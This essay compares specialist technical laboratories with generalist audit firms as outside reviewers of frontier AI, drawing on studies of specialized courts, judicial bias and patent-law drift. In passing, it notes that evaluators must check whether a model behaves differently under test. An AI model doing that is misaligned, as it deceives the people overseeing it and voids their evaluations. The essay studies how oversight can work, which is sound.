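# Specialist versus generalist reviewers for overseeing frontier AI systems

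## What makes a reviewer a specialist or a generalist?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the systems that run on them. A company that builds such models and has to name an outside reviewer can pick a small technical laboratory whose staff do little except test AI, or a large audit firm that examines banks, hospitals and software vendors and now takes AI companies as clients too. Six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, have agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The White House accord behind that promise calls for an "auditor or evaluator" (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), so either choice would satisfy it. Desai (2026), whose firm Schellman sells assessments of this kind,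 objects in *Schellman CEO* that the accord does not define who is qualified.

Few people have the skill to check a frontier model, and many of them have worked for the companies they would be checking or remain close to those companies. A technical specialist may therefore notice more problems but be less willing to report them than a generalist, who may be more independent but miss the problems altogether. People designing courts and regulators have long had to decide whether to use specialists, generalists or some division of labor between them, but the question is new for AI.

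People use the terms "review," "evaluation," "audit" and "assurance" loosely. "Review" is the broadest and covers any case in which an outsider examines and judges a company's models or safeguards. An evaluation is a technical test in which an evaluator gives a model tasks, or tries to get past its safeguards, and records what happens. An audit compares what a company does with a written standard. The auditor reads policies, samples records, interviews staff and signs an opinion on the company's controls, which are its procedures for catching trouble, such as requiring a second person to approve every release. Firms that do audits across many industries call the work assurance.

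### Two kinds of concentration

The laboratory can be called a specialist and the audit firm a generalist, but these labels combine two things that can vary separately. The political scientist Lawrence Baum distinguished them for courts in *Specializing the Courts* (2011). "Judge concentration" is the degree to which a judge's work is limited to a narrow set of cases, and "case concentration" is the degree to which a field's cases all go to a few judges. For AI oversight, "reviewer concentration" is a better name for judge concentration.

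Reviewer concentration is the share of a reviewer's cases that come from a given field, and case concentration is the share of all cases in that field that the reviewer handles. Four American examples differ on these measures.

| Reviewer | Reviewer concentration | Case concentration |
|---|---|---|
| Judge on an ordinary federal appeals court | Low: criminal, contract, immigration and many other appeals | Low: judges across the country share each field |
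| Judge on the US Tax Court | High: tax disputes and almost nothing else | Middling: colleagues share the work, and taxpayers can take some disputes to other courts |
| The Federal Circuit, which has sole jurisdiction over patent appeals | Middling: the court hears several other fields as well | High: the country's patent appeals all go there |
| Generalist judge who writes most of her court's antitrust opinions | Low: antitrust is a sliver of her work | High inside her court, low across the country |

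A judge can be an antitrust specialist even if few of her cases involve antitrust. *Antitrust Courts* (Ginsburg and Wright, 2013) reports that antitrust made up less than one percent of the caseload in each of twelve federal appeals courts, which together issued around forty antitrust opinions a year, or three or four per court. A judge who wrote all of her court's antitrust opinions would still spend most of her time on other things, but lawyers in her region would be right to think of her as the antitrust judge. This kind of informal specialization is common. *Is Too Much Specialization a Bad Thing?* (Wasserman and Slack, 2021) cites empirical work showing that many federal judges write a disproportionate number of opinions in certain fields.

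Vladeck's review gives two clearer examples. Bankruptcy judges hear only bankruptcy cases, so reviewer concentration is high, but those cases are spread across many judges, so case concentration is low. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which rules on government requests for intelligence surveillance, has low reviewer concentration because its judges give it a small part of their time, and high case concentration because every application has to go through it.

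Specialization is a matter of degree. Baum (2010), in *Judicial Specialization and the Adjudication of Immigration Cases*, describes a continuum from judges for whom no field is a substantial part of their work to judges who hear cases in only one field. People can become more specialized without anyone deciding that they should. In fiscal year 2009, petitions against decisions of the Board of Immigration Appeals made up about 13 percent of new cases in the federal appeals courts (7,518 of 57,740). The share was much larger in two of those courts, so their judges had become partial specialists in immigration.

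Baum also argues that specialization should be measured by individual judge more than by court. He cites a 1977 survey that found 12 percent of judges on state courts of general jurisdiction were hearing only criminal cases, and he would class such judges as specialists whatever cases their court could formally hear. By the same reasoning, people on an audit firm's permanent AI team are specialists, even if most of the firm's income comes from other work.

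How concentrated the cases are depends on what the other AI companies do, so one company's choice between a laboratory and an audit firm doesn't settle that either. If all six signatories hired the same audit firm, it would handle every case under the accord while AI remained a minor part of its business, much like the surveillance court. If they hired six different laboratories, the arrangement would be more like bankruptcy, with cases spread widely among reviewers who each have a narrow focus.

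### What an expert is expert in

Concentration measures what a reviewer spends time on, which is only a rough guide to what the reviewer knows. Ginsburg and Wright treat concentration and knowledge as separate dimensions. For instance, the competition tribunals of Canada and the United Kingdom can seat members with a background in economics or business alongside judges, so a panel can have specialist knowledge even if some of its members do not.

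In AI review, the word "expert" covers at least three skills. Suppose a company reports that its new model could not help an amateur make a dangerous virus. Checking this takes someone who understands models well enough to phrase requests, supply tools and repeat attempts until the model performs as well as it can, and to tell whether it behaves differently under test. Otherwise, a low score may only reflect poor testing. It also takes someone who understands the danger. A virologist can say which laboratory step most amateurs fail at and whether the model's fluent instructions for that step would work, but an expert on cyberattacks cannot. Finally, someone has to weigh evidence and controls by checking whether the company tested the model it released, whether the records are complete, who could switch off a safeguard, and whether anyone would notice. Auditors ask such questions in every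 industry and don't need to know virology to ask them.

Desai draws part of this distinction. She writes that technical evaluators understand model behavior, emerging capabilities and attack scenarios, that assurance professionals know governance, internal controls and supporting evidence, and that neither background qualifies a person to assess everything. She has a commercial interest in concluding that AI companies need auditors, but her division is sensible. It is also incomplete, because it treats knowledge of the danger as part of knowledge of the model. That may do little harm for cyberattacks, since people who test software for a living often know both, but it leaves a real gap in biology, where an engineer who can get the best out of a model has no particular reason to know whether a protocol for growing a virus is sound.

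So calling a reviewer a specialist requires saying what it specializes in. The laboratory may specialize in models but be a generalist about dangers, testing for cyberattacks one month and chemical weapons the next. The audit firm specializes in a method that it applies to many subjects. Baum similarly remarks that all full-time adjudicators are at least specialized in judging. Some products already try to combine skills. Desai describes a joint offering from the accountants' body AICPA and the AI certifier AIUC, which pairs a conventional examination of a company's controls with technical tests of its AI agents, repeated every quarter.

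### What specialization might gain and cost

Advocates of specialized courts usually claim three benefits: efficiency, expertise and uniformity. Ginsburg and Wright define efficiency as more decisions of the same quality from the same resources, and expertise as better decisions. Uniformity means that the law is consistent, so the outcome does not depend on which judge hears the case. Scholars sometimes call these the "neutral virtues" because a court could gain all three without shifting its policy toward either side.

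The argument for efficiency rests on the division of labor. Judges who see antitrust claims every week, rather than every year or two, learn more quickly to spot hopeless ones early. The same repetition should also build expertise, meaning a surer grasp of terms and concepts. Both benefits come from reviewer concentration, whereas uniformity requires one body to hear all or nearly all the cases. This distinction matters for AI because one audit firm serving the whole industry might apply a consistent standard without understanding models very well, and half a dozen excellent laboratories might produce results that nobody can compare.

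Uniformity also has a drawback. Richard Posner, the judge and legal scholar, objected that when one court hears every case on a subject, the supreme court above it can no longer choose among competing answers. Ginsburg and Wright think the benefits of uniformity outweigh this loss in antitrust, where the parties' briefs already supply alternative arguments. The objection is probably stronger in a field where testing methods are still new and a second laboratory's different result may be the only sign that the first got something wrong.

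The mildest risk of specialization is a narrow outlook. Judge Diane Wood, whom Ginsburg and Wright quote, warns that someone who works only on antitrust can forget what it is for and how it relates to neighboring areas of law such as consumer protection. If regulators tend to be overcautious or to stretch their mandates, a generalist judge who reviews many agencies is also more likely to recognize the habit than a judge who reviews only one.

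Over the years, a narrow outlook can turn into doctrinal drift, the gradual movement of a body's standards away from the wider law or purpose it serves. Critics have accused the Federal Circuit of this. Drift doesn't require outside pressure. Ginsburg and Wright observe that judges like to believe their work matters, and they expect most judges on an antitrust court to come to see antitrust as a worthwhile project and to take an expansive view of it. An AI evaluator could drift similarly if it kept refining a test that had become easy to run and lost sight of the harm the test was supposed to detect.

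Capture is a reviewer's lasting bias toward the interests of those it reviews. Corruption can cause it, but so can ordinary good relations. It usually comes from a repeat player, a party that appears before the same reviewer many times and can therefore put effort into the relationship and the rules. In a specialist antitrust court, the obvious repeat player is the government's competition agency. The agency has good reason not to mislead judges it will face again, and the judges learn that they can rely on it. Ginsburg and Wright suggest that after some years the judges may accept the agency's reading of the facts as reasonable too readily. In AI review, the repeat player would be the company.

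Baum points out that concentrating a field's cases among fewer people is likely to make interpretation more uniform, but it also gives outsiders who care about the results fewer people to influence.

One weakness of generalists is information dependence, a reviewer's reliance on the reviewed party for the facts and concepts needed to judge it. An auditor who cannot tell whether a safety test was hard has to ask the company, and may adopt the company's idea of a hard test along with its answer. Distance from the industry therefore does not guarantee independent judgment. Specialists also depend on the company for access to the model and its records, but they are better able to notice what is missing.

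Ginsburg and Wright expect a specialist court to make fewer errors than a generalist one and to show more bias. They call the claimed benefits "somewhat speculative", found no empirical basis for the belief that specialist judges work faster, and concede that evidence of interest groups lobbying over appointments is hard to find. Both the benefits and the risks are hypotheses that need testing against a record.

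### Why look to courts

Courts have the longest record of using both specialists and generalists. Baum notes that through 1900 the Court of Claims was the only permanent specialized court in the US federal system. Congress added others over the following century, and they now include the Tax Court, the Court of International Trade, the bankruptcy courts and a court for veterans' claims. These operate alongside a large number of generalist judges. Unah and Williams (2018), in *What Is So Special about Specialized Courts in the United States?*, find that the trend is also growing in other countries. In some fields, specialists and generalists review the same dispute. At the end of 2009, about 240 specialist immigration judges decided whether noncitizens could stay in the United States. A specialist board heard the appeals, and generalist appeals judges reviewed the board's decisions.

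Judges also publish and sign their reasons, and higher courts affirm or reverse their decisions, so anyone willing to take the time can count the results.

The record is hard to interpret, however. Ginsburg and Wright set out to compare how generalist and specialist courts around the world handled the same questions of antitrust economics, measuring sophistication by references to the economic literature. They abandoned the comparison because very few courts had ruled on the questions, and most of those that had were in the European Union, where rulings of the European Court of Justice bind them to the same answers.

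Another difficulty is that nobody assigned specialization at random. According to Vladeck's account for Jotwell, Baum concluded that the wish to shape the substance of judicial policy has been the most influential motive for creating specialized courts. Baum also found that specialization changes policy most when officials pick judges already committed to a policy, when the judges have strong incentives to favor one side, and when other provisions of the law creating the court push the same way. A specialist court may therefore favor the government because its judges have spent years hearing one kind of case, or because its founders designed it to.

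## Do specialist judges decide better than generalists?

The fairest test would be to give specialists and generalists the same case and compare their answers with the known correct answer. Courts never do this, so researchers have instead used invented cases, or real ones where some chance circumstance happens to make the comparison reasonably fair.

### Bankruptcy judges and common errors

In *Heuristics and Biases in Bankruptcy Judges* (2007), Rachlinski, Guthrie and Wistrich gave five invented cases to 113 US bankruptcy judges, 36 percent of those then serving, at a training conference in Seattle. The researchers wrote versions of each case that differed only in a detail that should not matter, and gave each judge one version of each case. Any gap between the average answers showed how far the detail had swayed the judges.

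One case tested anchoring, the tendency of a number people have just seen to influence the number they give next. The judges had to set an interest rate on a bankrupt borrower's restructured loan, a regular part of a bankruptcy judge's work. The Supreme Court had recently told bankruptcy judges to start from the prime lending rate and add something for risk, and had held that the rate in the original contract had no direct relevance. Every judge read that the parties agreed the original rate was irrelevant, but half also read that it was 21 percent. Those who saw the number set an average rate of 7.13 percent, and the others set 6.33 percent. The difference was in the direction anchoring would predict, but it narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.066).

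Another case tested framing, the effect of describing the same choice as a gain or as a loss. A company owed $600,000 more than it owned. One plan would pay creditors $200,000 for certain, and the other offered a one-in-three chance of paying them everything and a two-in-three chance of paying nothing. The certain plan won 92 percent of the judges when the text described how much debt would be paid, and 73 percent when it described how much would stay unpaid.

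Other details made no measurable difference. People usually blame a harmful act more than a harmful failure to act, but the judges were about as willing to forgive a man's debts when he had moved his inheritance into a losing stock as when he had failed to sell one. They forgave 56 percent of a student loan when the borrower had a name that Americans tend to associate with Black women, and 58 percent when she had a name they associate with white women. Neither a debtor's apology nor a subtle reminder of death (the debtor had worked as a gravedigger) had a measurable effect, although an earlier study had found that municipal judges who wrote about their own deaths set bail at an average of $450, compared with $50 for judges who did not.

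No generalists ruled on these cases, so they can't show whether specialization explains this resistance. For anchoring and framing, Rachlinski and colleagues compared the bankruptcy judges with 167 federal magistrate judges from their own earlier experiments. Magistrate judges also come through merit selection but hear all kinds of disputes. An irrelevant number moved the magistrates' answers by 0.41 standard deviations and the bankruptcy judges' by 0.37. Framing shifted choices by 15 percentage points among the magistrates and 18.5 among the bankruptcy judges. The tasks differed, since the magistrates were valuing injuries and settlement offers, and the researchers admit that the comparison is clumsy.

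Comparing the bankruptcy judges with one another avoids that problem because they all worked on the same cases. They ranged from newcomers to a judge with 28 years on the bench, and the veterans were no harder to sway than the newcomers. But only about fifty judges read each version, so the researchers could easily have missed a modest benefit from experience.

The questionnaire supplied much of the relevant law, so it tested judgment more than knowledge. Rachlinski and colleagues accept that specialists may still know their field better, but they found no sign that people learn to ignore a misleading number after years of making similar decisions. An AI company that opens a review with its own estimate of a risk gives the reviewer a similar anchor, and experience may offer little protection against it.

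### Economics training and antitrust appeals

The usual argument for specialists is that outsiders cannot follow some of the evidence. Antitrust cases often depend on statistical models of prices and markets, and in an American Bar Association survey of 42 antitrust economists, only 24 percent thought judges usually understood the economic issues. Baye and Wright (2011), in *Is Antitrust Too Complicated for Generalist Judges?*, looked for signs of this problem in 714 decisions from 1996 to 2006. Generalist federal district judges made 641 of them. Administrative law judges at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal agencies that enforce antitrust law, made the other 73.

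Baye and Wright called a decision economically complex if the judge's opinion used any of 14 terms, such as "regression," "game theory" or "economist." This test classed 222 decisions as complex and 492 as simple. They judged the quality of a decision by whether a party appealed it. They reasoned that parties who have hired their own economists can tell when a judge gets the economics wrong, and will not usually pay for a hopeless appeal.

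Parties appealed 50.5 percent of the complex decisions and 26.2 percent of the simple ones. Much of that gap came from differences in case type, plaintiff and court. With those held constant, complexity still raised the chance of an appeal by about 11 percentage points.

Some of the judges had taken a basic economics course at George Mason University that lasted about two and a half weeks. Critics called such courses junkets and accused the organizers of promoting free-market views. In simple cases, parties appealed the trained judges' decisions about 11 percentage points less often than those of untrained judges, other things equal, although the result was significant only at the looser 10 percent level. Baye and Wright found no benefit in complex cases and concluded that basic economics training is enough only for simple ones.

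The conclusion about complex cases is uncertain. Trained judges wrote only 97 of the 714 decisions, and the published figures imply a margin of error of about 24 points for the effect of training in complex cases. A benefit as large as the one in simple cases could therefore have gone undetected. The measure of complexity also depends on what the judge writes. A judge who has just learned some economics may discuss an economist's testimony that a colleague would have skipped, which moves the case from the simple group to the complex one.

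Baye and Wright also counted how many antitrust opinions each judge had written before. Each additional opinion lowered the chance of an appeal by a fraction of a percentage point, an effect statistically indistinguishable from zero. They infer that the repeated exposure a specialist court would provide is a poor substitute for training in economics. But a large share of the judges had written few or no antitrust opinions, and the difference between a judge's first case and her third is weak evidence of how well someone who hears antitrust disputes every week would decide them.

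### What an appeal measures

The judges in that sample who came closest to being antitrust specialists were the FTC's own administrative law judges. Parties appealed 92 percent of their decisions, against 27 percent for the district judges. This gap is not a reliable measure of how well the two groups decided, because appeals from the administrative law judges go to the commission, which had brought the cases. Baye and Wright cite the antitrust lawyer Douglas Melamed, who counted 16 such cases between 1983 and 2008. The losing side appealed all 16, and the commission upheld all 12 rulings against the accused companies and reversed all four in their favor. Those reversals reflect the commission more than the quality of the judges' work.

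Low appeal rates are ambiguous too. In the Seventh Circuit, a group of federal courts in the Midwest, parties appealed only 17 percent of antitrust decisions, about half the average for the whole sample. Two well-known antitrust experts, Richard Posner and Frank Easterbrook, sat on its appeals court. Trial judges under them may have learned better economics, or lawyers may have been able to predict how the two would vote and saved their clients the cost of an appeal.

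Parties are also more likely to hire economists, and to appeal, when more money is at stake. Baye and Wright had no direct measure of the stakes or of how good the lawyers were, so some of the effect they attribute to complexity may be due to one of these instead. Their sample also leaves out disputes that settled before a judge published a decision, and those that remain tend to be close cases.

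Reversal rates seem to be a better measure because a higher court has at least examined the decision, but they assume that the higher court is right. If generalist appeals judges overturn a specialist because they misunderstood her, her better answer counts as an error. Higher courts reversed 14 percent of the trained judges' appealed decisions and 24 percent of the untrained judges', but the sample was too small for the difference to be statistically significant.

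Another way to compare specialists with generalists is to take questions that divided the appeals courts and check whether the specialists took the side the Supreme Court later adopted. This method doesn't rely on the parties' decision to appeal in the original case, but it still measures judges by their agreement with nine generalists, and only on questions hard enough to divide courts.

District courts generally assign cases to judges at random, but the judges chose whether to take the economics course. Curious and diligent judges may have been more likely to attend, and parties might have appealed their decisions less often even without the course. The benefit in simple cases persisted when Baye and Wright controlled for the appointing president's party and whether the judge held an advanced degree, but neither is a close measure of diligence.

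### Specialists and ideology

Researchers can more easily measure how well a judge's politics predict her votes than whether those votes are correct. In *Judicial Specialization and Ideological Decision Making in the US Courts of Appeals*, Curry and Miller examined 606 votes that 112 judges cast in 202 antitrust appeals between 1995 and 2005. They counted a vote to find a violation as liberal, because liberals generally favor stronger enforcement. They estimated each judge's ideology from the politics of the president and senators involved in the appointment.

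They looked separately at judges who had an antitrust background before joining the bench, such as work at the FTC, and at judges who wrote significantly more antitrust opinions than random assignment would produce. For each group, they then estimated how likely a very liberal judge and a very conservative judge would be to find a violation in an otherwise typical case.

| Type of judge | Very liberal | Very conservative |
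|---|---|---|
| Neither antitrust background nor unusually many antitrust opinions | 23% | 24% |
| Antitrust background before appointment | 37% | 26% |
| Unusually many antitrust opinions | 49% | 17% |

Ideology made a large difference among judges who wrote many antitrust opinions but almost none among the ordinary judges. Only five judges had written that many. The pattern held when Curry and Miller left out each of the five in turn, but the estimates are rough, with a 90 percent interval of 2 to 31 percent for the very conservative specialist. The result for judges with an antitrust background was weaker, and it was not significant at conventional levels when the model included both kinds of specialization. Years on the bench made no difference.

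Curry and Miller's explanation draws on psychological research showing that people who know a subject well hold more consistent attitudes about it. A judge with liberal instincts but little knowledge of antitrust may not see which side of a technical dispute fits her principles, but a specialist will. The causation could run the other way, because judges with strong views about antitrust have more reason to ask to write the opinions. Either way, the specialist's opinion guides later courts, so the law may end up further from the center than the other judges on the panel would have chosen.

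Curry and Miller suggest that specialists' opinions may be better crafted as well as more ideological, and they don't claim to know whether the results are better overall. But the choice of judge matters more when the judge is a specialist. Rachlinski and colleagues found a similar pattern in Seattle, where Republican bankruptcy judges forgave an average of $34,323 of the student loan and Democratic judges forgave $50,972. The researchers had rarely seen such party differences among other judges, and they warned that whoever appoints specialists may find their decisions easier to predict.

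### When chance picks the judge

Bankruptcy courts provide better evidence on the value of practice because they assign large corporate cases to judges at random, so new and experienced judges should get equally difficult cases on average. *Financial Costs of Judicial Inexperience* (Iverson, Madsen and colleagues, 2023) uses this random assignment to study public companies in Chapter 11, which lets a business keep operating while it reorganizes its debts. An earlier version, which Iverson and colleagues (2017) summarized for an Oxford law blog, covered 1,310 filings and 309 judges over more than three decades.

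Cases before new judges spent 19 percent more time in bankruptcy and had 31 percent higher legal and professional fees. Creditors recovered 21 percent less of what the companies owed them. New judges took longer to rule on motions, and the parties filed more reorganization plans. Iverson and colleagues estimate that small changes in policy could have increased creditors' recoveries by about $16.8 billion across the companies they studied.

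All these judges were specialists, so the comparison is between beginners and veterans in one field. It is still relevant to generalists, who would see large corporate bankruptcies so rarely that each one might feel like the first. Most new bankruptcy judges have already practiced bankruptcy law, as Rachlinski and colleagues note, so the beginners probably knew the law but had to learn how to run a large case, including which requests to decide immediately and when to stop the parties from stalling.

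The team's 2018 draft, *Learning by Doing*, estimated the learning period at about four years. Judges learned faster when they handled more corporate cases and a wider range of businesses, which suggests that a specialist can benefit from variety within the specialty. Companies with inexperienced judges were also less likely to reorganize and emerge from the process, so the lower recoveries for creditors don't seem to have resulted from saving more companies.

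Domestic violence courts allow a more direct comparison between specialized and ordinary courts. Nashville assigned low-income defendants to courtrooms arbitrarily, and some of those accused of domestic violence went to a specialized court and others to a traditional one. *Specialization in Criminal Courts* (Golestani, Owens and Raissian, 2023) compared the two using misdemeanor records from 2000 to 2006. Defendants in the specialized court were more likely to have their cases resolved by trial rather than by a guilty plea. Specialization therefore changed how the court worked, though more trials do not by themselves prove that its decisions were better.

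Puerto Rico opened specialized domestic violence courts in different regions at different times, so researchers could compare regions that had one with regions that didn't yet. *Improving Judicial Protection in Intimate Partner Violence Cases*, a 2025 study of all the island's civil domestic violence cases from 2014 to 2020, reports a considerable improvement in judicial protection for victims. *Domestic Violence Courts* (2015) covered 24 criminal courts in New York and found a small reduction in reoffending among convicted offenders. The New York courts also convicted and incarcerated more of their male defendants, but not more of their female defendants.

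These courts may differ from ordinary ones in more than the judge's experience. A city that sets up a domestic violence court may also give it dedicated prosecutors, services for victims and closer supervision of offenders. If fewer people reoffend, the judge's expertise may explain only part of the drop.

### Speed or quality?

The legal scholar Chad Oldfather argues that specialists speed up courts more reliably than they improve decisions. His *Judging, Expertise, and the Rule of Law* starts from two meanings of "expert." In the weaker sense, an expert knows more than the person asking. In the stronger sense, an expert also thinks differently, like a chess master who sees relationships among the pieces that a beginner misses.

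Psychologists find that experience alone rarely makes people experts in the stronger sense. Most people reach an acceptable level and stay there. Going further usually takes about ten years of deliberate practice, which means working on specific weaknesses and getting feedback on the results. Lawyers get little of this once their senior colleagues stop correcting their drafts, and judges don't receive a planned series of increasingly hard cases. Oldfather therefore expects a specialist judge to reach roughly the same insight as a generalist, but sooner.

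He also draws on the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who collected political experts' forecasts and checked them against events. Credentials and years of experience made almost no difference to accuracy, but style of thinking did. Experts who drew on many sources and doubted their own theories did better than those who explained everything with one big idea. Knowledge of a field improved the first group's forecasts but could make the second group's worse, because it gave those experts more ways to explain away evidence against their theory. The antitrust specialists Curry and Miller studied might have had the same problem, although we can't tell from their votes whether they were rationalizing or applying a sound principle consistently.

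The best reply to Oldfather is that speed and quality are hard to separate when time is short. Rachlinski and colleagues calculate that a federal judge who works 2,000 hours a year on an average docket of more than 390 cases has about five hours for each. A generalist who spends three of those hours learning the vocabulary has two left for the dispute, while a specialist can spend nearly all five on it. Oldfather partly concedes this, since his doubts about specialists apply most strongly when time and resources are unlimited.

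Experts may also do better in their normal work than in an experiment. Oldfather cites a review by Karol Ross and colleagues, who report that bias often shrinks when experts work on familiar problems in their usual setting. The judges in Seattle had a short questionnaire and no lawyers to point out what was missing. The bankruptcy results also count against the idea that expertise only saves time, because experienced judges' cases ended sooner and left more money for creditors. Yet some of that money may be what shorter cases save in fees and delay, and the judges' learning curve, which levels off after about four years, looks a lot like the plateau Oldfather describes.

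The best-supported benefit of specialization is in managing a steady flow of similar cases, where a judge has to make many procedural decisions and delay is expensive. Some training in the basics probably also helps generalists with the simpler cases in a technical field. Advocates of specialist courts expect the largest benefit where the expert evidence is hardest to follow. This is plausible but unproven, because none of these studies directly compares full-time specialists with generalists on such evidence. There is even less reason to expect specialists to be immune to errors such as anchoring. Rachlinski and colleagues argue that when experts avoid errors of judgment that other people make, it is usually because of a rule of their profession more than because of practice. Civil engineers, for example, learn to add a margin of safety beyond what they judge necessary.

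## Do specialist courts drift away from the wider law?

A court's rules may move further each year from those that other courts follow, even when each judge applies the existing rules correctly. Studies of individual judges therefore can't show this doctrinal drift. In *Specialized Adjudication* (1990), the legal scholar Rochelle Dreyfuss described how it could happen.

### How drift happens

In most areas of federal law, about a dozen regional appeals courts can face the same question. Their judges read one another's opinions, and a court sometimes abandons an answer that no other court accepts. If the disagreement lasts, the Supreme Court has a reason to step in, and this process, which lawyers call percolation, has given it the competing answers that Posner valued.

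When Congress sends every case in a field to one court, legal questions no longer percolate through several courts that can test different answers. The court's first answer applies nationwide immediately, and no court of equal rank can reject it, so its judges have less need to write opinions that would convince a skeptic. The Supreme Court also has no conflict between courts to resolve. The judges may become attached to a way of reasoning without seeing the cases in other fields where it leads to bad results. The lawyers who regularly appear before them come to share their assumptions and learn which cases to bring if they want to stretch a rule. If the judges agree, the next case starts from the stretched rule. Congress can still overrule the court, but legislation is slow.

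Dreyfuss admits that drift is hard to tell from expertise. A specialist court that departs from what generalists do may have drifted from the wider law, or it may understand its field better than they do. She judges such a court by whether the lawyers, litigants, scholars and legislators who deal with it are generally pleased with it. But the people who use a court most may be pleased because its drift has favored them. There is better evidence of drift when judges from outside the field examine the specialists' reasons and reject them, as the Supreme Court has done several times in patent law.

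### A single court for patents

Before 1982, a patent owner who lost at trial appealed to the regional appeals court, and regions differed widely in how often their courts upheld patents. The Eighth Circuit, in the Midwest, had not upheld a patent in 25 years, according to a source cited by Mark Lemley in *Patent Law's Short-Lived Era of Normalcy* (2026). Atkinson, Marco and Turner estimate in *The Economics of a Centralized Judiciary* (2008) that trial courts in the most favorable region were about 52 percentage points more likely to uphold a patent than those in the least favorable, other things equal. Patent owners therefore tried to sue in favorable regions.

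According to Dreyfuss (2014), in *Abolishing Exclusive Jurisdiction in the Federal Circuit*, Congress created the US Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit mainly to relieve overloaded courts. Patent cases took generalist judges a long time, and industry wanted the same rules everywhere. Howard Markey, who became the court's first chief judge, told Congress that someone who does brain surgery every day will do yours much quicker than someone who does it every couple of years. Dreyfuss points out that Markey didn't promise the surgery would be better.

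Some people worried about capture and narrow thinking, so Congress gave the Federal Circuit several fields besides patents. The patent lawyer Donald Dunner (2013), in a speech on the court's history, described this mixture as an answer to earlier fears about a specialized patent court.

The new Federal Circuit judges began by adopting the precedents of the Court of Customs and Patent Appeals, an older specialized court that had reviewed the Patent Office's decisions and tended to see patents as essential to progress. These replaced the regional courts' patent precedents. *The Federal Circuit Enriched Patent Owners Without Eliciting Better Inventions* (Hou, Png and Xiong, 2023) describes three ways the judges then made patents harder to attack between 1982 and 1985. Two concerned obviousness, the rule that nobody can patent something that would have been obvious to a person with ordinary skill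 in the field. The judges gave more weight to indirect signs that an invention was not obvious, such as commercial success, and they counted fewer earlier inventions as relevant. They also required "clear and convincing" evidence from anyone who challenged a patent.

The effect was large and quick. Lemley reports that courts upheld about 36 percent of the patents they ruled on in the 1970s and have upheld a steady 55 percent or so in the decades since. Atkinson and colleagues cite estimates that the chance of a trial court upholding a patent rose by 26 percentage points in 1982, and that the chance of an appeals court not affirming a ruling of invalidity rose by 29 points in 1983.

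But the court did not favor patent owners on every question. A patent owner wins only if the patent is valid and the other side infringed it. Henry and Turner (2006), in *The Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit's Impact on Patent Litigation*, examined decisions from 1953 to 2002 and found that the new court was no more reluctant than its predecessors to affirm rulings of no infringement.

Hou and colleagues tested whether the public got better inventions in return. The new court changed the law more in some regions than in others, so they compared patents across those regions. They associate the court with an 11.7 percent rise in the average commercial value of patents and a 3.6 percent fall in technological quality, measured by how often later patents cited an invention. Both estimates are imprecise, and their confidence intervals include zero. The study found no evidence that inventions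 improved, but it can't establish how much patent owners gained.

### The Supreme Court steps in

An injunction is a court order that makes someone stop doing something. Under the ordinary rules, a judge grants a permanent one only after considering four factors: whether the winner has suffered harm that can't be undone, whether money would be enough, which side would suffer more, and whether the order would hurt the public. Under patent law, judges "may" grant injunctions on these principles. In 1984, Federal Circuit judges acknowledged that trial judges had considerable discretion over whether to do so. By 2005, the Federal Circuit judges were applying a "general rule" that a patent owner who won would get an injunction except in unusual circumstances.

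The Supreme Court rejected that rule in *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), after a jury found that eBay had infringed MercExchange's patent on a kind of electronic marketplace. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for the Court that the four factors apply to patents as they do elsewhere, and noted that the Court had repeatedly refused to make injunctions automatic in copyright cases.

Chief Justice John Roberts's concurring opinion helps explain the Federal Circuit's rule. Courts had granted injunctions in the vast majority of successful patent cases since the early nineteenth century, so the rule was close to what judges usually did, but it treated the usual result as a required one. Justice Anthony Kennedy explained that this had begun to matter because some companies now made no products and used patents mainly to collect fees. By threatening an injunction over one small component, they could force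 a manufacturer to pay far more than the component was worth. Judges could take this into account when weighing the four factors, but the general rule mostly prevented them from doing so.

Generalists make this sort of mistake too. The trial judge in the same case had refused an injunction partly because MercExchange was willing to license its patents and did not use them commercially. Thomas held that this reasoning was also too sweeping, because a university might license its inventions for good reasons and still deserve an injunction.

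The other major correction concerned obviousness. To make decisions more consistent, the Federal Circuit required anyone who argued that an invention merely combined old ideas to show some teaching, suggestion or motivation to combine them. Dreyfuss describes a 1999 case about an orange leaf bag printed with a jack-o'-lantern face. Ordinary leaf bags and a book explaining how to stuff a bag and paint a pumpkin face on it already existed, but the court found the printed bag patentable because none of these sources suggested combining them.

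*KSR International Co. v. Teleflex Inc.* (2007), a U.S. Supreme Court case, concerned a patent on an adjustable car pedal with an electronic sensor attached at a fixed point. An earlier patent already showed such a pedal without the sensor, and manufacturers could buy suitable sensors off the shelf. The trial judge saw little difference between the patent and what already existed, and ruled the invention obvious. The Federal Circuit reversed because he had not applied the test strictly enough. The appeals judges thought an inventor would have had no reason to look at the earlier pedal, because it was designed to solve a different problem, keeping the force needed to press the pedal constant.

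The Supreme Court unanimously rejected this "rigid approach" because a competent engineer can use an old idea for a new purpose. But Justice Kennedy wrote that the older patent court had "captured a helpful insight" when it introduced the test in 1961. Many inventions combine things that already exist, so it is sensible to ask why anyone would have put them together. Over the following decades, the specialists had turned that question into a strict requirement that could override common sense.

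### Drift, mandate or changing cases?

Congress may have wanted some of the rise in validity. Lemley writes that many people, including judges on the court, believed Congress had created it to strengthen patents. The official record gives that belief only limited support. A commission that Congress set up in 1972 to study the appeals courts had rejected a separate patent appeals court, and the lawmakers who later created one talked mostly about workload and uniformity. But uniformity alone would probably have made rulings less favorable to patent owners in the friendliest regions as well as more favorable in the hostile ones. Hou and colleagues estimate that rulings shifted toward patent owners by 107 percent on average. The smallest change was a 2 percent shift away from patent owners in the Tenth Circuit, which Atkinson and colleagues identify as the friendliest region before 1982. In effect,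 the new court brought the rest of the country up to roughly the most generous existing standard.

The specialists could reply that the generalists had drifted first. Congress wrote the obviousness rule into the patent statute in 1952, apparently to lower the very high bar the Supreme Court had set for patents. Some regional courts kept applying the high bar, partly because the Supreme Court took fourteen years to interpret the new wording and its interpretation was ambiguous. A court that upheld more patents was therefore arguably closer to the statute. This defense doesn't extend to injunctions, because the statute expressly left those to the ordinary principles.

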